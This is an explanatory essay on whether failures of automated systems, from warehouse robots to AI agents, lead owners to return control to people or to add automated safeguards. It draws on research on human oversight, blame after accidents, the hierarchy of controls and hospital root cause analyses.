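# After automation fails: whether people regain control or more automated safeguards are added

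## The question and the kinds of remedy

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. An old example is an airliner's autopilot, and a newer one is the AI agent, a program that uses a language model (the technology behind chatbots) to carry out a job of many steps without instructions for each. All automation involves some delegation, meaning that somebody decides to let the system act without a person approving each action. When such a system fails badly, its owner, often with a regulator, has to decide what to change. They can give decisions back to people, leave the system running with more automatic safeguards, or do some of both. Quite a few people expect serious failures to push control back towards humans. Investigators have written up the failures of automated systems since at least the 1980s, so this expectation can be checked.

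An invented case illustrates the options. A warehouse runs forty robots that carry shelves to packing stations, planning their own routes through aisles where people also walk. A robot rounds a corner, hits a worker who is kneeling to pick something up, and breaks her leg. Its software had classified her as a box. A supervisor monitoring the fleet on a screen was looking at a different aisle.

Withdrawal means switching the automation off, wholly or in part, or returning the task to people. For example, the company could park the robots and go back to people with trolleys, or keep the robots out of any aisle where people walk.

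It could also keep the robots and give people more control over them. Each robot might wait at a blind corner until a packer presses a button, or every worker might carry a remote control that halts any robot nearby. This kind of remedy, called restored human authority, gives a person back the power to approve, override or stop the system.

The company could instead focus on the supervisor by sending him on a course, forbidding him to look away from the screen for more than ten seconds, or firing him. Operator discipline covers training, rules, monitoring and punishment for the people who run the system. It does not return control to them, though it is easy to mistake for that because it deals with people. After a two-day course, the supervisor has the same powers as before, and the robots drive the same way.

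The other two kinds of remedy are independent safeguards and software safeguards. An independent safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts power to the motor on contact, works even if the main control system is wrong. A software safeguard is an automated check or limit in the code, such as a rule that robots slow to walking pace within three metres of a person, or a test with kneeling dummies that every new version must pass. The slow-down rule is probably cheaper than forty bumpers, but it would not have protected the woman in the aisle, because it relies on the same software that had classified her as a box. Safety engineers have long ranked devices ahead of instructions to staff.

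A real company would likely do several of these at once, so the sorting applies to each change rather than to the whole accident. Some reactions fall outside it. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and extracted responses from 6,893 of them. They started from a taxonomy that other researchers had built from 13 published frameworks, and used a language model to assign the labels, with a manual check of 300 texts. Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 went to subcategories they added for company and government responses that the frameworks didn't cover, such as switching features off, suspending products, suing, paying compensation and retraining staff. Air Canada, for instance, suspended its chatbot, which is a withdrawal, after an incident that cost it US$482 in refunds plus legal costs. Another new category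 is denial, for organisations that reject responsibility and change nothing. Denial is not a remedy, because a remedy has to be a change that somebody makes to stop the failure happening again.

The catalogue is useful, but it cannot show whether people regain control, because none of its named subcategories covers returning a decision to a person. The closest match, "professional review and oversight", is one of many examples under training and support.

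### Who acts, who approves, who can stop it, who watches

After an accident like the one in the warehouse, a spokesman may well promise to keep a "human in the loop". This commits the warehouse to very little, because the phrase has at least three meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces them to separate fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, someone who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, someone whose feedback helps train the model. The warehouse could keep its promise in the machine-learning sense by paying staff to label photographs of kneeling people, without giving anyone more power over a moving robot.

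A better test is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their whole classification on this test. If the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is a "gate". If the process runs by default and the person can prevent or alter the result, the person is a "switch". They point out that in an influential scale of automation levels, published in 2000, this difference appears as just one more step. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so a robot whose supervisor doesn't respond waits at the corner. At level six the human has a limited time to veto, so the robot goes once that time runs out.

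There are four things to find out about any automated system: who or what acts by default, who must approve, who may stop it, and who only watches. On the evening of the accident, the robots acted by default, nobody had to approve anything, and the supervisor watched. He could also have stopped a robot if his screen had a stop control, but the description "he was monitoring the fleet" leaves that unclear.

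People often treat watching a system and being able to stop it as one power, because the two often go together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer, at the top level of autonomy, can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control. A person can also have one power without the other. A security guard may see the camera feed but have no stop button, and a packer who has a button may be facing the other way. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of. This matters for remedies generally. The warehouse, for example, can make its robots wait for permission without making them any worse at finding shelves.

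Two complications recur in real cases. The first is that the answers can differ between decisions made by the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that, within one minute, can ask the driver to confirm a lane change, pick a route that the driver can override, and brake in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

The other complication is that a person can have a power without using it well. An approval gate holds an automated action until a person agrees to it. If a busy warehouse had one at every corner, someone would be pressing "yes" hundreds of times a shift. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who oversee AI agents get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The same problem arises in law. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing",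 and Baum and Laux argue that, on that wording, having a person rubber-stamp each output could be enough to avoid the restriction. The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and they think a well-prepared person with a switch may satisfy that requirement better than a bored person at a gate. Restored human authority therefore refers only to what a remedy allows a person to do. How well the person does it needs separate evidence.

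Kill switches show why remedies have to be sorted by these roles and not by equipment. Suppose the warehouse installs a kill switch that immediately cuts power to all forty robots. If the supervisor presses it, the company has restored some human authority. If a program trips it whenever two robots report a collision within the same minute, it is a software safeguard, and nobody on the floor has gained any authority. The hardware could be identical in both cases, and the company could accurately describe either one as a kill switch.

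A device is harder to classify when a person picks its threshold. Baum and Laux call this influence anticipatory, because the person sets limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. The person has real influence over the robots in general, but no one makes a decision when the threshold trips, so the device still belongs with the software safeguards.

### The argument that failures bring people back

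The expectation that control will return to humans usually rests on an argument about competition. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Rivalry pushes firms to delegate more and more to automated systems.
2. Failures punish the firms that delegate too much.
3. The firms that survive, and those looking on, learn caution.
4. So human control returns.

Some people who reject the conclusion support the first step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight of AI to be at a significant competitive disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete at all. They see this as part of a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which raised an earlier version of this worry, predicts that overseers will check an AI's outputs carefully at first, but that firms will drop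 the checks for efficiency after months or years without a correction. Both papers offer forecasts rather than measurements, but they give reasons to believe the first step.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the second step most clearly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the risks of handing over whole tasks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", and they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their evidence is driverless-car companies, an example that needs separate scrutiny. Their argument also depends on firms bearing the cost of accidents. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been common in industry because firms could leave that cost to others, and that regulation ended the races by making firms pay. If the injured packer's medical bills fall on her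 and a temp agency, the warehouse has not been punished, and the argument fails at the second step.

Some data support step three. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, a study of fatal accidents in American coal mining from 1983 to 2006, found that organisations learn how to prevent disasters both from their own and from those of others. *No Firm Is an Island* describes how industry-level actors also draw lessons from a serious failure and press them on individual firms, so onlookers don't have to work out the lessons alone. In the warehouse trade, an insurer or a safety regulator could do this.

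The coal study is about preventing disasters, so a mining company that bought better gas detectors and one that sent more inspectors underground could both have fewer deaths and count as having learned. Getting from step three to step four requires a premise that people seldom state, which is that firms learn to delegate less rather than to automate better. Without it, the first three steps can all be true while the robots get bumpers, slow-down rules and a better camera, and nobody gets to decide anything new.

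The first step even counts against this hidden premise, because the rivalry that pushed the warehouse to buy robots continues after the accident. If an approval button adds ten seconds at every corner and a bumper adds no delay once it is fitted, the company has a standing reason to prefer the bumper. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes this point more generally, although its conclusion is optimistic. It argues that in most settings, requiring a human to approve every action gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe rival wins. The forms of control it favours include audits and monitoring by people, but also fail-safes and circuit breakers that halt operations automatically at a set threshold. This argument supports better-controlled automation much more than it supports the idea that people will go back to approving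 what machines do.

The hidden premise could still be true. Firms might delegate less after a failure where no good automated safeguard exists yet, where the law requires a person, or where customers won't come back without one. Whether they do has to be settled case by case.

### Three questions, and a warning about famous failures

The choice of remedy tends to depend on what the investigators blame. If they blame the supervisor, a training course or dismissal looks like the natural remedy. If they blame the camera software, the company will fix it. If they blame the decision to let robots and people share an aisle, the company may put up a fence. The finding also affects how much attention is left for other problems, since according to *Driven to Distraction*, failures that result from human error absorb a large share of an organisation's limited attention.

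Then, what did the owner or the regulator change? Promises do not count, and each change goes into one of the five kinds.

Which remedies are still in place some years later may matter most, but press coverage almost never addresses this. The approval button might be removed during the second Christmas rush, after a year in which nobody pressed "no", while the bumper stays on because removing it would save nothing. A count of remedies in the month after the accident would give both the same weight.

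The answers come from failures that somebody wrote about at length, which are not a random sample. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a series of filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive and reach someone who reports it, and the report has to be picked up by the database and fit its definitions. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people with the means to complain is more likely to get through than slow, scattered harm. For example, a broken leg might be recorded, but back pain among a hundred workers trying to keep up with robots would probably not be recognised as an AI failure.

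The number of recorded AI incidents depends on who keeps the record. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions that human editors review. They found 9,218 in a monitor that sorts news automatically, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may record one event several times.

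News coverage is even weaker on remedies. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with any report that the editors had tagged as a response. Of the 163 reports with that tag, 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response, which requires an official public statement from whoever allegedly built or ran the system. The few that did, including one about a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, expressed an intention to improve but gave no details of what would change.

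That is a good reason to rely on accident inquiries, court records and companies' own detailed write-ups, but it also biases the sample. An inquiry usually ends in recommendations, and a regulator or newspaper may follow them up, so a sample of famous failures probably overstates how often failures lead to change. It is harder to guess whether the sample favors cases where people regained control or cases where devices were added. If a warehouse quietly put a person back at the corner after a near miss, or removed that person again two years later, no inquiry would record it.

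## How blaming human error shapes the remedy

Investigators of the warehouse accident would list the events involved, including the software's mistake and the supervisor's glance at another aisle. To name a cause, they would have to decide which events mattered most, and several things would make them more likely to blame the supervisor.

### Where the search stops

Each event on the list has its own causes. The supervisor missed the robot because he was watching forty of them on one screen. He was alone because a manager had cut the second post, and the manager cut it because the plan for buying the robots depended on saving that salary. The events don't determine where an investigator should stop tracing causes. Even if two investigators agree on every fact, the one who stops early will write "inattention" and the one who keeps going will write "understaffing".

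Investigators often stop for practical reasons. Johnson and Holloway, in *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, note that most investigating agencies have a small core staff, and that people skilled in software forensics are in short supply. Few people could work out why the software detected a box, whereas interviewing the supervisor takes little specialist skill. People also disagree about how far back a search for causes should go. An investigator can trace many failures to the regulator, but regulators work within legal and political limits, and senior managers may not know how their staff use a complex machine from day to day.

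Investigators also look for departures from what should have happened, so their findings depend heavily on which standards were written down beforehand. If the supervisor's job description requires him to watch the whole floor and the robots' specification doesn't cover kneeling people, then he broke a rule and the software didn't. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same imbalance in American aviation rules. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly because the pilot has spent hours watching instruments and suddenly has to fly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

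Many investigators follow a manual. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight such manuals and found that all of them relied on "complex linear" models of accidents, in which several failures, some old and some recent, combine to produce the harm. The well-known "Swiss cheese" model, for example, pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Although the manuals covered human, technical, organisational and informational factors, the causes that investigators found still reflected the assumptions they had started with, and those causes then typically became the list of things to fix.

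In a follow-up, *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), the same three researchers interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. They found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was already available. The available remedies therefore partly determined which causes investigators identified. For example, if a warehouse's safety department can order retraining but can't change the staffing budget, it will probably attribute an accident to a lack of training.

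Reiman and Rollenhagen argue that major accidents have contradicted accepted ideas about safe operation, but that people have then explained the accidents, in hindsight, as fitting an existing theory. Because firms can explain failures away like this, failures may not teach them caution.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

The investigators know that the evening ended with a broken leg, but the supervisor did not know it would. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, is the classic study of how such knowledge affects people's judgment. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure historical event or a psychotherapy case, along with four possible outcomes. One group got nothing else. Four other groups were each told in an extra sentence that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of the four were told something false.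 Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been, and rated how relevant each fact in it was.

One passage was about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, and students who believed the British had won gave them 57%. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the average estimate of the Gurkhas' chances from 21% to 38%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

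The relevance ratings may matter more for accident inquiries. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one run of the experiment, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, the warehouse's computer logs might hold thousands of uncertain classifications from that evening, all harmless except one. To someone who knows about the injury, that one looks like a warning anybody should have caught.

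Fischhoff's students were also largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them. In two further experiments, people who had been told the outcome overestimated what they would have known without it, and what others who hadn't been told had known. Asking investigators to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

These numbers are less certain than the study's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants in the relevant study, and two failed. One of the failed attempts, from 2025, concluded that the original has low replicability. Results from students reading about the Gurkhas also may not apply to professional investigators with months to spend on a case. But part of the problem doesn't depend on the psychology. An investigator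 has information that the supervisor lacked, and has to work out how the evening looked without it before deciding whether the supervisor was careless.

### The person approach and the system approach

Safety researchers have spent decades trying to get investigators to look past the operator. Their argument is usually put in terms from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished a person approach from a system approach. The person approach is to blame an error on the individual's "forgetfulness, inattention, or moral weakness". The system approach is to assume that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations, examine the conditions they work under, and try to build defences that prevent errors or limit the damage. In a paper on disasters in complex technologies, Reason argues that front-line operators are rarely the main instigators, and that more often they trigger weaknesses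 that managers created long before.

Under the person approach, the supervisor needs a course or a warning because he looked away. The company should instead change the arrangement under the system approach, because anyone watching forty robots alone will eventually be looking at the wrong aisle. Software companies use a version of the system approach in "blameless" postmortems, written accounts of an incident that avoid faulting individuals.

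Official investigators turn out to name organisations quite often. Johnson and Holloway read the major aviation accident reports that the American and Canadian transport safety boards issued from 1996 onwards, 26 from the United States and 27 from Canada. Two analysts separately sorted every cause and contributing factor into categories. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, summarise the results:

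| Share of causes and contributing factors | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human error | 37% | 50% |
| Organisation | 48% | 22% |
| Equipment | 12% | 20% |
| Other | 3% | 8% |

The Canadian sample has far more private pilots in small aircraft, where one person does nearly everything and there is little organisation to fail, so the comparison does not show that Canadian investigators are harder on pilots. Johnson and Holloway also examined 22 American reports on ships and found proportions similar to those in American aviation, with about 53% of factors organisational and 27% individual. Preliminary results for three periods of American reports suggest that the share of operator error fell between 1976–1984 and 1996–2004, then rose in 2004–2006.

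The detailed Canadian figures are less encouraging. One analyst classed 31 of 53 probable causes as human error, and the other 33 of 44. Company management accounted for one probable cause in the first analyst's list and none in the second's. It made up more of the contributing factors, 10 of 35 for one analyst and 19 of 71 for the other. The Canadian board lists causes and contributing factors together, so the analysts had to judge which were which. Both had long experience of safety-critical systems and no airline's interests to protect, yet they still tended to class individual error as a cause and management as a contributing factor. Johnson and Holloway acknowledge that the results reveal something about the analysts as well as the board.

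These are also specialist public agencies. A company investigating its own warehouse will usually have less expertise, and finding fault with one employee is less damaging to it than finding fault with its business plan.

### The person nearest the machine

News coverage and public discussion of an accident begin long before the final report is published. Elish uses the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, to show what can happen in the meantime. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers accidentally blocked the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and switched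 off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated described systemic problems at the plant, including its "mindset", but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

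Elish calls the operators' position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had limited control over what it did. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that responsibility stayed with them after much of the control had moved to designers, managers and automatic systems.

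She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident becomes news immediately and somebody was visibly at the controls.

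Experiments are more useful for judging how common this is, because a few well-chosen accidents cannot show it. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) describes five studies in which people read about a fatal crash. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a standby driver, who was supposed to step in if the main driver made an error. Either could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant versions, the main driver failed to swerve, the standby driver failed to intervene, and a pedestrian died. On a 100-point scale, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death.

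In the first study, with 786 Americans, human drivers scored about 17 points higher than machine drivers, although both had made mistakes. Having a human in the car also reduced the machine's score. A machine as main driver scored 68 points when the standby was also a machine but 57 when the standby was human, even though it drove the same way in both cases. In the second study, a fully automated car with no standby driver scored 76 points, compared with 60 for a machine with a human on standby.

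The gap shrank as the studies became more realistic. It was about 11 points when participants read mock newspaper articles, and under 3 points when the researchers repeated that test on a nationally representative sample of 2,000. The smaller difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak support for a theory. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will under-react to faults in automated cars and that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers. They have good evidence for the direction of the effect, but much weaker evidence that it is large enough to decide a court case. Their participants also judged invented crashes, without the lawyers, experts and news coverage that surround a real one.

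When the main driver was driving safely and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the standby driver, whether human or machine, so they did not blame humans automatically. People blame the machine less when a person has also failed. That situation is common in automated systems because a person is often assigned to watch them. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, attention soon turned to the operator behind the wheel. Amazon has blamed incidents involving its AI coding tools on "user error".

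This gives companies a reason to keep a person in the loop that is unrelated to preventing accidents. If the warehouse puts a second supervisor in front of the screen and another robot hits someone, there will be two people to share the blame with the software. Neither Elish nor Awad and colleagues show that companies add people for this reason. But when a company announces more human oversight after a failure, it is worth checking whether the new overseers can intervene.

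### What each finding leads to

If the inquiry concludes that the supervisor made an error, the company's obvious response is to discipline him, but it can also decide that people are bad at watching forty robots and give the job to a second program. The same finding can therefore support either keeping a person in the job or removing him. Elish cites a local journalist who said, in a documentary twenty years after the Three Mile Island accident, that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened and shut off the pumps. Anyone who accepts that account has an argument for making it harder for operators to override the automatic system.

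If the inquiry instead blames the design, the company might train the software on more pictures of kneeling people or redesign the supervisor's screen. After the Three Mile Island accident, the presidential commission's central recommendations included more attention to human factors engineering, the practice of designing controls and displays around what people can notice and do. Better displays help operators use the powers they already have, without changing who decides what.

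A design finding can sometimes give people more authority. If investigators decide that the flaw was a missing stop control, the company may well add one. But the usual findings don't address the original decision to delegate, so an accident can lead to a remedy without anyone asking whether the robots should have been moving among people with nobody's approval.

Defenders of systemic investigation have a fair reply to this. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, treats human error as the start of an investigation rather than its conclusion, and wants investigators to find out how the error connects to people's tools, tasks and organisation. The engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control and covers managers and regulators as well as operators. An investigator using either method could ask whether one person can supervise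 forty robots, or whether the robots should wait for permission at corners. Elish similarly thinks it reasonable to question whether the safety driver's job in Tempe made sense at all, since people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly from a machine.

So systemic investigation can question the decision to automate, but it is harder to say whether it often does. The categories that Johnson and Holloway used for the Canadian reports include aircraft design, maintenance, regulation and company management, but not the decision to automate. The analysts created their categories as they read, so they could have added one for that decision if they had seen a reason to in the reports. Its absence is only weak evidence that investigations rarely question automation, because many of the Canadian accidents involved small aircraft with little of it, and a poor decision to automate could easily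 have been placed under "design" or "company management".

Even an investigation that does question the delegation may not return control to people. Engineers on Google's self-driving car programme considered having the car handle all the driving except in the most difficult or unexpected situations, when a human would take over. According to Elish, they decided that they could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem". They concluded that dividing the work this way didn't make sense, so they chose to build a car that would not need a human driver.

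## Why safety engineering prefers devices to people

The choice Google's engineers made fits an old preference in safety engineering. Safety engineers rank a remedy higher the less it depends on a person doing the right thing at the right moment.

### The hierarchy of controls

The *Hierarchy of Controls*, a widely used ranking from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels. Employers are supposed to start at the top and move down only when they have to.

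Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, such as plant-based printing inks instead of solvent-based ones. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area. Personal protective equipment, such as hard hats and respirators, comes last.

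In the warehouse, keeping robots out of every aisle where people walk would eliminate collisions. Replacing the robots with much lighter ones would be substitution, and a bumper that cuts the power is an engineering control. The supervisor's course and the ten-second rule are administrative controls. Shin guards for the packers would be protective equipment.

Machine designers and the American military use similar lists. ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, has three steps, which Keyence's *3-step Method*, a page from a company that makes sensors, sets out in order of priority. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, has five. The levels match only roughly:

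| NIOSH | ISO 12100 | US military |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Inherently safe design | Choose a design without the hazard |
| Substitution | Inherently safe design | Alter the design to reduce the risk |
| Engineering controls | Safeguards and complementary measures | Engineered features or devices |
| No separate level | Information for use | Warning devices |
| Administrative controls | Information for use | Signs, procedures and training |
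| Protective equipment | No separate step | Same level as training |

The military standard is the strictest about the measures at the bottom of the list. Its users may not record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings, however extensive. If an accident could kill or permanently disable someone, they should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A robot that can break a leg could probably kill a person who is kneeling, so training the supervisor would not be enough.

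NIOSH explains the order of its hierarchy of controls by noting that the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A bumper works even when workers are tired or hurrying at the end of a shift, and nobody has to remember to use it. A supervisor may forget a training course within months, and whoever covers the supervisor's holidays may never have taken it.

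Designing a hazard out ranks above guarding against it because even a well-designed guard may fail, or people may defeat it, as ISO (2003) put it in an earlier edition of the machine standard. A packer who is tired of robots stopping for no reason could wedge a piece of cardboard behind the bumper switch. An aisle with no robots doesn't need a switch that someone could tamper with.

Decent evidence supports this order. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 attempts to make workplaces safer. Engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches, particularly when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Training was ineffective without other measures. However, only 16 of the studies were randomised trials, and only about a third were of high quality. The review covers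 only physical injuries to workers, so it can't establish that the same order holds for a program that loses money or refuses people benefits.

### What a second safeguard adds

Layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the process industries, quantifies the preference for devices over people. An engineer estimates how often a dangerous situation will arise and how often each safeguard will fail to stop it, then multiplies these estimates. The figures below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

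Suppose that once a year a robot heads for someone who hasn't seen it. A camera sets off an alarm on the supervisor's desk, and he has a stop button, but he fails to respond one time in ten. There is also an interlock, a device that physically prevents an unsafe action. When someone steps through a light beam across the aisle, the interlock cuts the power to the robots there. It fails one time in a hundred.

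- With only the supervisor, the accident rate is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one accident every 10 years.
- With only the interlock, it is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years.
- With both, it is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years.

If a very good training course halved the supervisor's failures, relying on him alone would still lead to an accident every 20 years, five times the rate with the interlock alone. He is still worth keeping, because accidents are ten times rarer with both him and the interlock than with the interlock alone.

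The multiplication is only valid if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose the company saves money by removing the camera and using the light beam to trigger both the alarm and the power cut. Dust on the beam's sensor stops it working one time in 200. To keep the comparison fair, the supervisor still fails one time in ten overall and the interlock one time in a hundred, but those totals now include the times when the sensor is dirty. The chance that both fail is

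c + (1 − c) × p × q

where c is the chance that the sensor fails, and p and q are the chances that the supervisor and the interlock fail when the sensor is working. Here c is 0.005, p is about 0.0955 and q is about 0.00503. The total is about 0.0055, or one accident every 180 years or so.

Each safeguard looks as reliable as before, but accidents are more than five times as frequent as you would expect from multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities. The supervisor used to reduce accidents by a factor of ten and now reduces them by a factor of less than two. Something similar would happen if one technician serviced both safeguards and made the same mistake on each.

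A supervisor who comes to rely on the interlock to catch the robot may also pay less attention to the alarm. This is an example of automation complacency, the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that usually works. If he starts to miss half the alarms, even two safeguards with separate sensors will allow an accident every 200 years instead of every 1,000. That is still better than the interlock alone, but most of the benefit of having him there is lost.

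### What hospitals do after accidents

Hospitals are a good test of whether organisations follow the order, because they review serious accidents in writing and researchers have graded the remedies. Many hospitals use root cause analysis, a structured review of what went wrong and what to change. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, classes remedies as stronger, intermediate or weaker. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this scheme in 2001, modelling it on the NIOSH hierarchy.

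Buying tubing that physically can't connect to the wrong machine is one of the stronger actions. Computer alerts about dangerous drug combinations are intermediate. Training, new policies, warning labels and having a colleague double-check a dose are weaker. According to the guide, weaker actions are often necessary but unlikely to be enough on their own, and every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action.

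Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 reviews from a 750-bed American teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. In 106 of them, the reviewers proposed remedies. Training was the most common at 20%, followed by changes to a process at 19.6% and reminders of existing policy at 15.2%. (The paper gives the total number of remedies as 731 in one place and 499 in another. The smaller number fits its reported average of 4.7 per review.)

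In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The reviewers concluded that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written" and that human error was a factor, so they proposed going over the policy again at staff meetings. Surgeons at the hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, despite the reminders and a separate review of each case. A hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year would probably have a few such cases whatever it did.

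Results at other hospitals are similar. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable*, graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 reviews conducted between 2010 and 2015 in the public health system of Victoria, Australia. They rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the reviews contained no strong recommendation. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking*, graded the recommendations from 300 investigations in three Australian states in 2022 and 2023, and rated 6% strong, 51% medium and 43% weak.

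Almost all the investigators in the later study said they had taken a systems approach, but 47% of the contributing factors they identified concerned people, such as staff decisions and communication within teams. In 32 of the investigations, they identified only factors of this kind.

A better method of investigation may not be enough to change the remedies. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven root cause analysis reports from an English mental health trust with seven produced using the systems-based method that replaced it. The newer reports were more systematic and involved patients and families more, but 89% of their 136 proposals were administrative controls, compared with 82% of the 57 proposals in the older reports. There is no sign that the new method led to stronger remedies. The comparison doesn't show that it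 made things worse either, because the sample is tiny and all the newer reports concerned deaths or homicides, while the older ones were more varied.

Clinical teams in four British hospitals also relied mostly on administrative controls when they searched for hazards before anyone was hurt. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) found that 35 of the 42 measures the teams planned were of this kind.

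One explanation is that the people who write these reviews choose what they can get done, as the Swedish investigators did when they stopped at causes with a practical remedy. Bowditch and colleagues also cite research in which investigators doubted that anyone would carry out their recommendations.

However, all of these studies grade remedies by type, so "weak" is a prediction about how well a remedy will work. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 articles on hospital investigations, found none with comprehensive data on whether the same accidents happened again. In one of the 11, local managers rated 277 completed actions and said that 84% had made things better or much better, though they had an obvious reason to rate them generously.

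Liberati and colleagues think that the hierarchy is a poor guide for hospitals. It puts all training on one level, from lectures to immersive group simulations, and leaves out whether a remedy suits the problem. If a nurse doesn't know how to recognise sepsis, teaching her may work better than any device. IV tubing that fits only one socket is a good solution to a problem that is always the same, but many problems in medicine vary. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the ranking mechanically, but it doesn't justify the sponge policy, since the staff already knew they were supposed to count.

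### Where human approval ranks

None of the three standard lists has a level for giving a person the power to approve or stop something. People who apply the lists have to decide for themselves where such a remedy belongs, and their decision seems to depend on whether anything enforces the person's involvement.

Liberati and colleagues classified two kinds of pharmacist check differently. They classed the check as an engineering control in one hospital, where the prescribing software would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it, but as administrative when a pharmacist came to the ward to check patients' medicines and talk staff through any errors. Bowditch and colleagues go further, and their example of a strong recommendation is to change an electronic record so that only a fairly senior doctor can authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team.

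Safety engineering is therefore more compatible with restoring human authority than its preference for devices suggests. An approval gate can rank well above a training course if the system physically can't proceed without the person. But the high rank reflects only how firmly the software requires approval. If the pharmacist misses one error in ten, the gate's failure rate in the calculation above is still one in ten.

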